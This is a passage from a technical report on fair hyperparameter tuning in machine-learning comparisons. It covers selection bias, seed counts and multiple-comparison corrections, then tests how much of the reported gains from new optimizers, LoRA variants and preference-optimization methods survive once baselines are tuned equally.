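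Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that the first estimator is biased but still recommended it. In their simulations, its estimates varied less from one search to the next and had a smaller average squared error than those of the unbiased estimator. They also ran 100 trials each of a neural network and a simpler text classifier, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. The unbiased estimator picked the wrong winner more often. However, they made this comparison at n = N, where the unbiased estimator is the best observed score and is at its least stable. When n is much smaller than N, the two estimators give nearly the same result, so the choice hardly matters.

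Luck in the search usually matters more than the choice of estimator. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, reanalysed the two document classifiers using samples of 25 runs. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 13 tries according to the unbiased estimator and after 20 according to the first estimator. In another sample, the LSTM never overtook the simpler network according to either estimator.

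They replaced the bootstrap with confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability. They first put limits on F at every observed score, then raise those limits to the power n to get limits for the best of n tries. The bands are for the median best score, which a search exceeds half the time. Their tentative rule is that the evidence for one method being better is strong if the two bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimate.

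Lourie and colleagues found that an 80% band needs about 6.25 runs for each try on the curve, so 48 runs give a useful upper limit only up to 7 tries. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, narrowed the bands by assuming a shape for the curve. Near the best configuration, they treat the average score as a quadratic function of the hyperparameters and add normally distributed noise from the seed. This model fitted well in three sets of 1,024 runs, including one that pretrained a 33-million-parameter language model. Researchers can also use it to make predictions for budgets larger than N, but they have to judge by eye where the assumed shape begins to hold.

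All these estimates assume that the tries are independent, as in random search. They don't apply to adaptive search or tuning by hand, where each choice depends on earlier results.

### Ranking optimizers at each search budget

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, by Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues, used the expected best score to rank optimizers at a range of budgets. The study compared variants of Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the older optimizer Adagrad. It used small networks on nine tasks, including image classification, sentiment classification and predicting the next character in *War and Peace*.

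Sivaprasad and colleagues treated the search distribution as part of the optimizer. They ran a wide random search on the benchmark tasks, kept the configurations within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to the values of each hyperparameter in those configurations. They used the same distributions for every task, as AlgoPerf later required of its entrants. Then they ran a large random search for each optimizer on each task and calculated how well the best of n tries would do.

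At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to be best on a randomly chosen task. The SGD variants were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. On the classification tasks, also tuning Adam's other three hyperparameters made results worse on average for budgets up to 16 tries. With large budgets, the fully tuned version came within 2–3% of the simpler one. Its search space includes the simpler version's settings, so in principle it can never be worse, but a random search may need very many tries to find those settings.

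Measuring the budget in computing time didn't change the ranking. However, the preliminary searches used to set the distributions ran on mostly the same tasks as the final comparison, and those runs didn't count toward the budget. Adam's default values for the other three hyperparameters also came from its inventors' earlier experience. The result therefore shows which optimizer is easiest to tune once people know roughly where to search. The networks tested were also far smaller than today's language models.

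### Selection bias and fresh runs

The best score in a search depends partly on the configuration and partly on luck. Even if each configuration's score is right on average, the winner's score is too high on average, because lucky configurations are more likely to win. Reporting the score used to pick the winner therefore overestimates its performance, which is called selection bias. The expected best score doesn't remove this bias, because it is calculated from the same scores.

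Suppose the true quality of the configurations has standard deviation s, and measurement noise adds an independent error with standard deviation e. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's measured lead over the average configuration is real only in the proportion

s²/(s² + e²).

With s and e both equal to 3 points, the best of 16 configurations will score about 7.5 points above the average, and half of that lead will disappear when someone measures the configuration again. If e is 1 point, 90% of the lead is real. Selection bias therefore favours methods with noisier scores and methods with more tries, even if the researchers use the same selection rule for every method.

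Hu and Tang measured the bias with language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Their system kept a rewrite if it improved accuracy on a small, fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These experiments changed prompts rather than training settings, but the same statistics apply to picking a training configuration by its score on a small test.

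Researchers should choose the selection metric before the search and use it for every method. They should pick the configuration using validation data, retrain it with fresh seeds, test the new models on held-out data, and report the average. Fresh seeds keep a lucky training run from inflating the reported score, and held-out data do the same for a lucky set of questions. Rudolph and colleagues used separate tuning and evaluation launches in their study of games for this reason. Retraining the top five configurations and reporting the best of them brings back some selection bias.

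Measuring again on unused data corrects the bias on average, but each measurement can still be noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

Retraining may be impossible when one run takes most of a lab's compute. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a statistical correction that gives valid confidence intervals for the winner from the original data. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the winner's performance was overestimated most with small samples, high noise and near-ties, and that aggressive corrections could make the estimate too low. When one option was clearly best, the bias was small and correcting it usually didn't help.

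A single score may also be the wrong basis for choosing the best run. For methods such as unlearning, which trade one ability against another, researchers should report the whole trade-off frontier.

### How many seeds

A comparison needs more seeds to detect a smaller difference. If the scores of both methods have standard deviation σ across seeds, about 16(σ/δ)² seeds per method give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

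*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. A claimed 2-point gain from three seeds is therefore weak evidence when training is this noisy.

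Other training setups vary much less. *SD-Search* (2026), which proposes a way to train models that answer questions by searching for information, retrained its new method and two others with five seeds each. The new method averaged 42.8% and AutoRefine, another reinforcement learning method, averaged 40.4%, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.2 to 3.6 points, so luck with seeds is unlikely to explain it. The third method, Thinker, averaged 42.9%. The interval for its difference from the new method runs from about −1.0 to 1.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two is better.

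The standard deviation in this calculation has to come from separate training runs. The same model can also give different answers each time it is tested with random sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small maths tests. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds about 3 points. Averaging many answers per problem reduces this noise but not the variation between training runs. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe and changed only the seed, the variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

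Repeating runs with different seeds can also miss the main source of noise. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained models on three separately generated batches of data, with eight seeds for each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data batch and unexplained differences between runs. If a method generates its own training data, researchers should generate new data for each repeat. In one part of the study, the scores formed two clusters, and the second appeared only with the tenth seed, so an average over five runs could have hidden the method's unreliability.

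### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers often compare a new method with several baselines on several benchmarks. If there is no real difference anywhere and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10 independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and 20 tests have a 64% chance.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values (each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no difference) from smallest to largest. With 10 tests, the smallest must be below 5%/10, the next below 5%/9, and so on until one fails. For either correction, the number of tests should include every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper.

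Stricter thresholds require more runs. With Bonferroni's correction for 10 comparisons, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference takes about 1.7 times as many seeds. Naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory is often better. Correcting the threshold also doesn't fix an inflated score. Hu and Tang note that a standard test's error rate holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, and picking the best candidate first breaks that condition.

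### What a report must disclose

A reader can check whether budgets matched only if the paper gives the same information for every method, including the baselines:

- the search space, with the bounds for each hyperparameter and the values held fixed
- how the researchers chose configurations, and how many they tried, including failed and preliminary runs
- the average compute per run and any rule for stopping runs early
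- the selection metric, the data used to calculate it, and the winning configuration
- the score of every configuration, and the number of fresh seeds in the final test

The full list of scores is especially useful because, after a random search, anyone can use it to calculate the expected best score at a smaller budget. Publishing it requires no extra training.

In 2019, few language research papers came close to this standard. *Show Your Work* checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a major 2018 conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of configurations tried and 8% gave the search bounds.

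Good disclosure can show readers that budgets were unequal. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports 200 trials of adaptive search for one method and a grid of 56 configurations for another, so the first method got more than three times as many tries. Both searches selected the configuration with the lowest final exploitability. The paper also reports that every method used the same initial learning rate, which means that neither search tested other values.

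A comparison with unequal budgets can still be useful. *Show Your Work* points out that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tries wouldn't change the conclusion.

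## How much of the gain from new optimizers and LoRA variants survives tuning

When researchers tuned the baselines as carefully as the new pretraining optimizers and LoRA variants, much of the reported gain disappeared in both cases. The best new optimizers kept an advantage, though researchers disagree about its size, while most LoRA variants performed about as well as plain LoRA.

### Tuning eleven optimizers separately

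AdamW changes each parameter w by the rule

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ/(√vₜ + ε) − ηλwₜ.

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes every parameter move by roughly η at each step, regardless of the size of its gradients.

AdamW handles each parameter separately, while optimizers such as Muon, Soap and Kron treat a layer's weights as a matrix and use matrix multiplication to reshape the whole gradient. Muon replaces the averaged gradient with a related matrix whose singular values (the amounts by which it stretches different directions) are all close to 1, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the step. Muon's developers claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, meaning it reached the same loss with half the training, and Soap's developers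 claimed a 1.4-fold speedup.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Their shortest runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Other runs used 2, 4 or 8 times as many tokens, since developers often train well past that ratio.

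They tuned in three phases. In the first, they started each optimizer near its inventors' published configuration and tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter while holding the rest fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss on held-out text by more than 0.003, then moved to the next hyperparameter, and cycled through them until no change helped. In one AdamW search, doubling the warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size cut it to 3.263. They ran this search for the three smaller models at the Chinchilla ratio and for the smallest model at the three longer training lengths.

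The second phase covered the longer training lengths for the 300- and 520-million-parameter models. To save compute, Wen and colleagues retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between settings in the first phase. These were learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and only the learning rate for Muon.

For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute. They predicted each of these hyperparameters, h, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, using the formula

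h(N, D) = αN⁻ᴬD⁻ᴮ + β.

They fitted the four constants α, β, A and B to the best values from the twelve smaller settings. To check the fit, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and the shortest training length. The predicted configuration gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They reported no such check for Muon.

This is a version of tuning to a plateau. Because it changes one hyperparameter at a time, it can stop at a configuration that only a joint change, such as a larger batch with a higher learning rate, would improve. The same risk applied to all eleven optimizers, though, and AdamW got far more tuning than in most earlier comparisons.

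### Speedups over a tuned AdamW

To measure speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different training lengths and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If Muon reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer achieved a speedup above 1.4x. Optimizers that handle each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2x, while matrix-based optimizers reached about 1.3x on models up to 520 million parameters, with the largest gains on the smallest model. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1x.

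A 2x speedup would cut the tokens needed by 50%, a 1.4x speedup by 29%, and a 1.1x speedup by only 9%. Matrix-based optimizers also do more computation at each step, though a good implementation keeps this overhead below 10%. An overhead near 10% would cancel nearly all of a 1.1x speedup. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, the average score on ten benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible improvement in ability.

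The Soap paper, one of the few to tune AdamW separately, claimed a speedup close to the one Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its claimed twofold speedup did not hold up, because a careful search can't correct a fault in the setup that affects one method more than another. The software used for Sophia had not fully shuffled the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is on shuffled text. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

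Even after tuning, the best optimizer depended on training length. Muon led at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 8 times. The ranking can also depend on hardware, through batch size. In a benchmark published at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise, beat Muon. Their most heavily tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens on a few GPUs, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 tokens on 128 processors. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so reducing noise helps more. Wen and colleagues think this explains most of the disagreement, though they call their investigation initial.

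### Why an early lead can disappear

Wen and colleagues compared optimizers only at the end of training, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate decays. Developers usually lower the learning rate from a high value toward zero during training, and some optimizers benefit more from this than others.

The one-parameter bowl from the start of this report, with loss ½λθ², shows one reason. Suppose every gradient includes random noise with variance σ², because each batch is only a sample of the data. With a constant learning rate η, θ keeps jumping around the minimum, and for small η the average loss stays about ησ²/4 above its lowest value. This excess is proportional to the learning rate, so it disappears as the rate falls to zero.

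Suppose that halfway through training, optimizer A has a loss of 3.00, of which 0.02 is this excess, and optimizer B has a loss of 3.03, of which 0.08 is excess. A seems to be ahead, but if the learning rate now falls to zero and neither optimizer learns anything more, A ends at 2.98 and B at 2.95.

Hyperparameters, like optimizers, can make early loss comparisons misleading. Wen and colleagues found that a different weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first but level off too high, so a researcher who tuned weight decay using the loss partway through training would pick the wrong value. To compare two optimizers at several training lengths, researchers need to run each optimizer separately at each length, with a complete learning-rate decay schedule for each run.

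### Rescaling settings from a small model to a large one

The fall in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 times matters because developers care most about models far larger than 1.2 billion parameters. If the trend continues, the new optimizers will offer no speedup at that scale. But nobody can tune such large models thoroughly, so their settings come from a scaling rule, and a bad rule could make a good optimizer look worse as models grow.

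Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that this is the likely reason for the conflicting results. They tune a small model and rescale its settings for larger models using μP (maximal update parameterization). μP sets the learning rate so that one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width (the number of values a layer passes on).

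AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate η at each step. A layer's output sums contributions from d incoming values, where d is the width. Because the weight changes are aligned with those values, the contributions mostly add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about ηd. Keeping this change constant requires η to shrink as 1/d, so a model three times as wide needs a third of the learning rate. Muon limits how much its update can stretch any input, so the change in the output doesn't grow with width, and the learning rate for a square matrix should stay the same. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon makes its learning rate too low as the model grows.

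Weight decay also needs to be rescaled with width. Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction of each weight removed per step should shrink as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. In the AdamW formula above, that fraction is ηλ. Under μP, AdamW's η already shrinks as 1/width, so λ can stay constant. Muon's η doesn't change with width, so a constant λ shrinks the weights of large models too much.

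Researchers tuned AdamW, Muon, Soap and Shampoo (an older matrix-based optimizer) extensively on a model of 190 million parameters, then used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. The three matrix-based optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size. The speedup shrank rapidly as models grew when the researchers kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead. Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 at the largest size when they scaled both as 1/width, a rule that works for AdamW.

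### Whether the speedup really shrinks

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | at least 400,000 | about 120,000 |
| Settings for the largest model | formula fitted to smaller searches | rule derived from theory, starting from one small search |
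| Speedup on the smallest model | up to 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| Speedup on the largest model | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |

The two studies agree on small models but disagree about the trend, and neither supports a twofold speedup. The difference in batch size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Both groups expect matrix-based optimizers to do better with large batches, and Wen and colleagues used the larger ones. The longer training doesn't seem to explain it either, because the speedup of these optimizers grew with the amount of data on Wen and colleagues' smaller models.

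The experiments by Qiu and colleagues show that a bad scaling rule can make a speedup shrink, but not that this happened in the study by Wen and colleagues, who fitted a formula to measured optima rather than keeping settings constant or scaling them as 1/width. Qiu and colleagues also gave AdamW well-scaled settings throughout. Their badly scaled runs therefore compared a mistuned new optimizer with a well-tuned baseline, so it is unsurprising that the speedup collapsed.

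Wen and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each size between 130 and 520 million parameters, so their formula can't explain the speedup's fall from 1.4 to about 1.3 over that range. Only the further fall to 1.1 depends on settings the formula predicted.

One specific reason to suspect those settings, though, is that they adjusted AdamW's weight decay for model size but not Muon's. Muon's hadn't seemed to need it on the smaller models, but the test for this accepted any value whose loss was within 0.0064 of the best, and width only doubled across those models, while it tripled from the smallest model to the largest. According to Qiu and colleagues, Muon is the optimizer that is harmed when weight decay isn't adjusted, and the harm grows with width.

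A small tuning error could explain the difference between speedups of 1.3 and 1.1, because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues use an estimate that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute, which would make the difference between the two speedups less than 1% of the loss. The AdamW check found an error of about 0.1%, so it is possible but unproven that Muon's settings were far enough off to account for that difference, since they would have to be several times further off than AdamW's were.

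Qiu and colleagues checked their settings more thoroughly. They doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models for all four optimizers, and no change improved the results. Bad settings therefore probably caused at least part of the decline, and a well-tuned Muon is probably more than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at about a billion parameters. Neither group tested this directly by training Muon with both sets of settings on the same data and at the same model size.

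There is little evidence for larger models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs to predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that prediction relies on the same disputed settings. Qiu and colleagues warn that μP may need a correction when width grows more than tenfold, because an earlier study with finer searches found that μP set Adam's learning rate too high. The developers of Kimi K2 trained a trillion-parameter model using a variant of Muon, which shows that the optimizer works at that size but not how much compute it saves.

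### The cost of carrying over a small-budget choice

Researchers often pick a method with short runs and keep it for a long one, even if they adjust the learning rate. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*, Shen and Li (2026) measured how much this can worsen results for looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, about 16 times on average in their training runs.

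Computing gradients through all 16 passes takes a lot of compute, so developers often compute them through only the last few. Shen and Li compared using the last four passes with using the last eight. Using four gave a slightly worse model after the same number of updates, but each update took 82% as long. They therefore gave the four-pass version about 22% more updates to make the training times about equal.

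At the small budget, a model of 144 million parameters did better with four passes than with eight in all five seeds, by 0.011 to 0.020 in loss. With four times the budget, that lead shrank in all four seeds tested, and eight passes did slightly better in three of them. Extra updates helped less because the loss was already falling more slowly. Another 22% of training therefore gained little, while the benefit of the deeper gradient had declined much less.

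To measure the effect of the wrong choice, Shen and Li selected a learning rate for each version at each budget, then trained with two new seeds. Keeping four passes at the large budget would increase the loss by 0.0034 in one seed and 0.0022 in the other, or 0.34% and 0.22% in perplexity. The penalty is roughly 2% of the compute, based on the optimizer study's rule of thumb and a loss of around 3.

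That penalty is small, and it wouldn't always arise. In a model of 388 million parameters, four passes were also better at the large budget, so carrying over the choice would have done no harm. Eight passes also used about a third more memory. The estimate excludes any penalty from carrying over the learning rate, because Shen and Li chose the rate again at the large budget. The best rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 between the two budgets, and the true shift may be larger because 0.016 was the highest rate they tried. When one optimizer's speedup over another is 1.1, a 2% error in compute is a fifth of the difference between them.

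### How LoRA variants change the first steps

With LoRA, a layer uses the weights W + sBA, where W is frozen and s stands for α/r. Let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W. The gradients for the two thin matrices are then

for B: sGAᵀ

for A: sBᵀG.

Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the model is unchanged at first. The gradient for A is therefore zero, and the first step changes only B. With plain gradient descent, that step changes the layer's weights by −ηs²GAᵀA, compared with −ηG in full fine-tuning. AᵀA keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in r randomly chosen directions. A can't start learning until B has grown, which is slow when the learning rate is small.

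*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants designed to avoid this slow start. PiSSA initializes A and B from the strongest components of the pretrained weights, then subtracts their product from the frozen weights so that the model still starts unchanged. LoRA-GA calculates the full gradient on some training data and chooses A and B so that the first step is as close as possible to that of full fine-tuning. LoRA+ keeps the standard starting values but gives A and B different learning rates.

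When B changes by ΔB and A by ΔA, the layer's weights change by about s(ΔB·A + B·ΔA). If A and B start with larger values, the same small changes to them change the layer's weights more. A new initialization with larger values can therefore act much like a higher learning rate, which would give it an advantage over LoRA whenever the shared learning rate is too low for LoRA.

Measurements of curvature support this account. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the loss at the start of training. PiSSA's was about 10 times LoRA's, which matches the tenfold gap between their best learning rates. LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best learning rate was only about 18 times lower. Initial curvature therefore predicts the direction of the adjustment but not always its size. It also can't explain differences between LoRA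 and variants with the same starting point, since their curvature differs only once training is under way.

### LoRA variants at their best learning rates

Papers on LoRA variants have reported large gains, including about 10% on maths for PiSSA and 37% on commonsense questions for DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weight changes separately. Lee and colleagues retested nine variants against plain LoRA. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, ran each configuration three times, and also varied batch size and rank for some models and tasks.

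The following accuracies (in percent) are from their maths tests on Gemma-3-1B, with a rank of 128 and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 | −3.8 |

As in the invented example earlier, which method wins depends on the shared learning rate. With each method at its best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.8. LoRA's best learning rate also rose with batch size, from 0.0002 at a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 at 128. Changing the batch size while keeping a learning rate from earlier work can therefore change which method wins.

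All ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other on maths with Qwen3-0.6B. That gap could be due to chance, because if runs varied about as much as they did with Gemma, the best and worst of ten identical methods with three runs each would typically differ by 0.6 to 1.4 points. In tests of LoRA and four variants on larger models, the gap between the best and worst method ranged from 0.43 points for Llama-2-7B on maths to 1.81 for Llama-2-13B. Some of these gaps may be real, but they are a small fraction of the gains first reported.

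The rank made a small difference too. On maths with Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 or less and led by 0.3 at rank 256. DoRA did best at low ranks, leading by 1.1 points at rank 8. A paper that tests a single rank can therefore give a variant a small advantage even if it tunes the learning rate.

### What is left of LoRA-GA's 11-point lead

He and colleagues found an even larger gap at a low learning rate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 maths examples with LoRA and many of its variants, using eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001, then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA beat LoRA by more than 11 points, 64.06% to 52.82%.

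At a learning rate of 0.0001, LoRA scored 75.51%. LoRA+ had the best score of any variant at any rate, 75.59%, so LoRA-GA's best score was at most 0.08 points above LoRA's. That is about one question on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. Nearly all of LoRA-GA's advantage at the lowest learning rate arose because LoRA had barely begun to learn at that rate. On HumanEval, a small programming test, only two variants scored higher than LoRA when each method used its best rate, both narrowly.

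These results come from one seed per configuration, so the order of the top methods means little. The conclusion that the large gaps disappear is better supported, because Lee and colleagues reached it with different models and three runs per configuration. But both groups trained on the same collection of maths problems, so their maths results are not fully independent.

Using the same settings for every method can also hurt a variant. In a separate test with a fixed learning rate, He and colleagues turned on dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training. Most methods' scores hardly changed, but LoRA-GA's fell from 72.02% to 51.33% because it calculates its starting matrices from gradients measured without dropout. They left dropout off in their main comparison, but if they had copied a LoRA recipe that included it, LoRA-GA would have appeared to perform badly.

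Some variants may still have advantages. Lee and colleagues didn't test LoRA-One, which also starts from the full gradient, but they mention it as a possible exception because its inventors swept learning rates thoroughly and still reported a gain of about 2%. A variant may also preserve more of the model's earlier knowledge, which accuracy on the new task doesn't measure.

A variant can also be easier to tune without having a higher peak. In the Gemma experiment, PiSSA did fairly well over more of the learning-rate range than LoRA. Applying the unbiased estimator from the previous section to all twelve learning rates gives an expected best score of 14.1 for PiSSA and 12.3 for LoRA with one random try, and 19.1 for PiSSA and 18.1 for LoRA with three. PiSSA's advantage depends on the range, which included many rates that were too low for LoRA. Most of the advantage would disappear for anyone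 who knew roughly where LoRA works best.

These small benefits have to justify any extra resources a method uses. DoRA needed 75% more memory than LoRA when He and colleagues measured both on the 8-billion-parameter model. In the Gemma experiment, DoRA's best score was 0.4 points higher than LoRA's, a difference within the variation between runs.

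## Preference optimization and reinforcement learning under shared and tuned settings

Methods for preference optimization and reinforcement learning have far fewer hyperparameters in common than optimizers like AdamW and Muon, or LoRA and its variants, which share most of theirs. PPO has several hyperparameters that DPO lacks, and the same symbol can mean different things in different methods. Two methods can therefore have the same listed settings without being equally well tuned.

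### The losses and their hyperparameters

PPO and DPO have the same goal, which is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π is the probability that the model gives that response. π_ref is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

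Besides the reward model, PPO uses a value model, which predicts the reward from each partial response. A token's advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than predicted. PPO minimizes

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1 on a single batch.

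GRPO usually keeps the clipped update but drops the value model. It samples G responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

If all G responses are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

DPO needs no sampling. For a pair in which a judge preferred response w to response l, it minimizes

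−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SimPO drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, and adds a target margin γ:

−log σ((β/|w|) log π(w) − (β/|l|) log π(l) − γ).

| Method | Hyperparameters besides learning rate, batch size and epochs |
|---|---|
| PPO | β, clipping range, weight of the value loss, two constants for calculating advantages, sampling temperature, updates per batch, and all settings of the reward model |
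| GRPO | group size, clipping range, sampling temperature, updates per batch, and β (often zero) |
| DPO | β |
| SimPO | β and γ |

### Why β = 0.1 means different things in DPO and SimPO

DPO's β multiplies a sum over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO's multiplies an average. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.01, then with β = 0.1 the quantity inside σ changes by 0.2 in DPO and by 0.001 in SimPO, so SimPO would need a β of 20 to match.

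*SimPO* (2024), which introduced the SimPO method, searched β values of 2.0 and 2.5 and γ values from 0.3 to 1.6. It reports that the best learning rate differs between preference methods, and suggests that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a better reference model for DPO, used similar ranges for SimPO and searched β from 0.005 to 1.0 for DPO. It first fixed the learning rate and tried 7 settings for DPO and 12 for SimPO, then tried 4 learning rates for each method's best 2 settings. DPO therefore got 15 runs and SimPO got 20, because SimPO has an extra hyperparameter.

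Researchers disagree about how hard SimPO is to tune. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends it as a starting point, partly because it was robust to hyperparameter changes, and suggests a β of 1.0 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO is highly sensitive to β, because β affects both how strongly training corrects wrongly ordered pairs and how quickly it stops adjusting for pairs that are already well separated. Both could be right if results change little for β between 1.0 and 2.5 but a lot at much smaller values.

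### The DPO against PPO dispute

By early 2024, developers had used PPO to train ChatGPT and Claude, while models trained with DPO had many of the best results on academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was really better or PPO had been set up badly.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" first gives a theoretical argument against DPO. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third 0%. In the only comparison in the data, a judge preferred the first response to the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two responses, and it is lowest whenever the second has zero probability. A model that gives the third response 90% and the first 10% therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though nobody rated the third response. PPO's penalty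 for moving away from the reference model rules this out. The example shows what DPO's loss permits, but how far a real model drifts also depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training.

Xu and colleagues then studied which parts of PPO affected its results. Rescaling the advantages within each batch, using large batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model helped most. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. For DPO, they varied the starting model and the preference data and tried repeated rounds of training. They clearly showed that earlier scores understated PPO's performance. Their evidence that PPO is better than an equally well-tuned DPO is weaker, because much of the work went into finding changes that improved PPO.

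*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a 13-billion-parameter model, using the same preference data for each. PPO did better with all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better at coding but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

The two methods again got different amounts of tuning. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues used settings from earlier work after finding in pilot experiments that these settings worked well across datasets. For PPO, they tested longer training, several updates per batch, larger prompt batches and different values of β. They compared the β values by average performance on the same benchmarks they reported, so PPO's scores may include some selection bias. PPO led by only 0.7 points, so a modest search for DPO might have changed the result.

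PPO's hyperparameter search was also incomplete. With the reward model used in the main comparison, performance fell as β decreased from 0.05 to 0.025, so the best value tested was at the top of the range. Ivison and colleagues found that generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so an equal-compute comparison would have allowed many more DPO runs.

### Twenty-seven configurations for each algorithm

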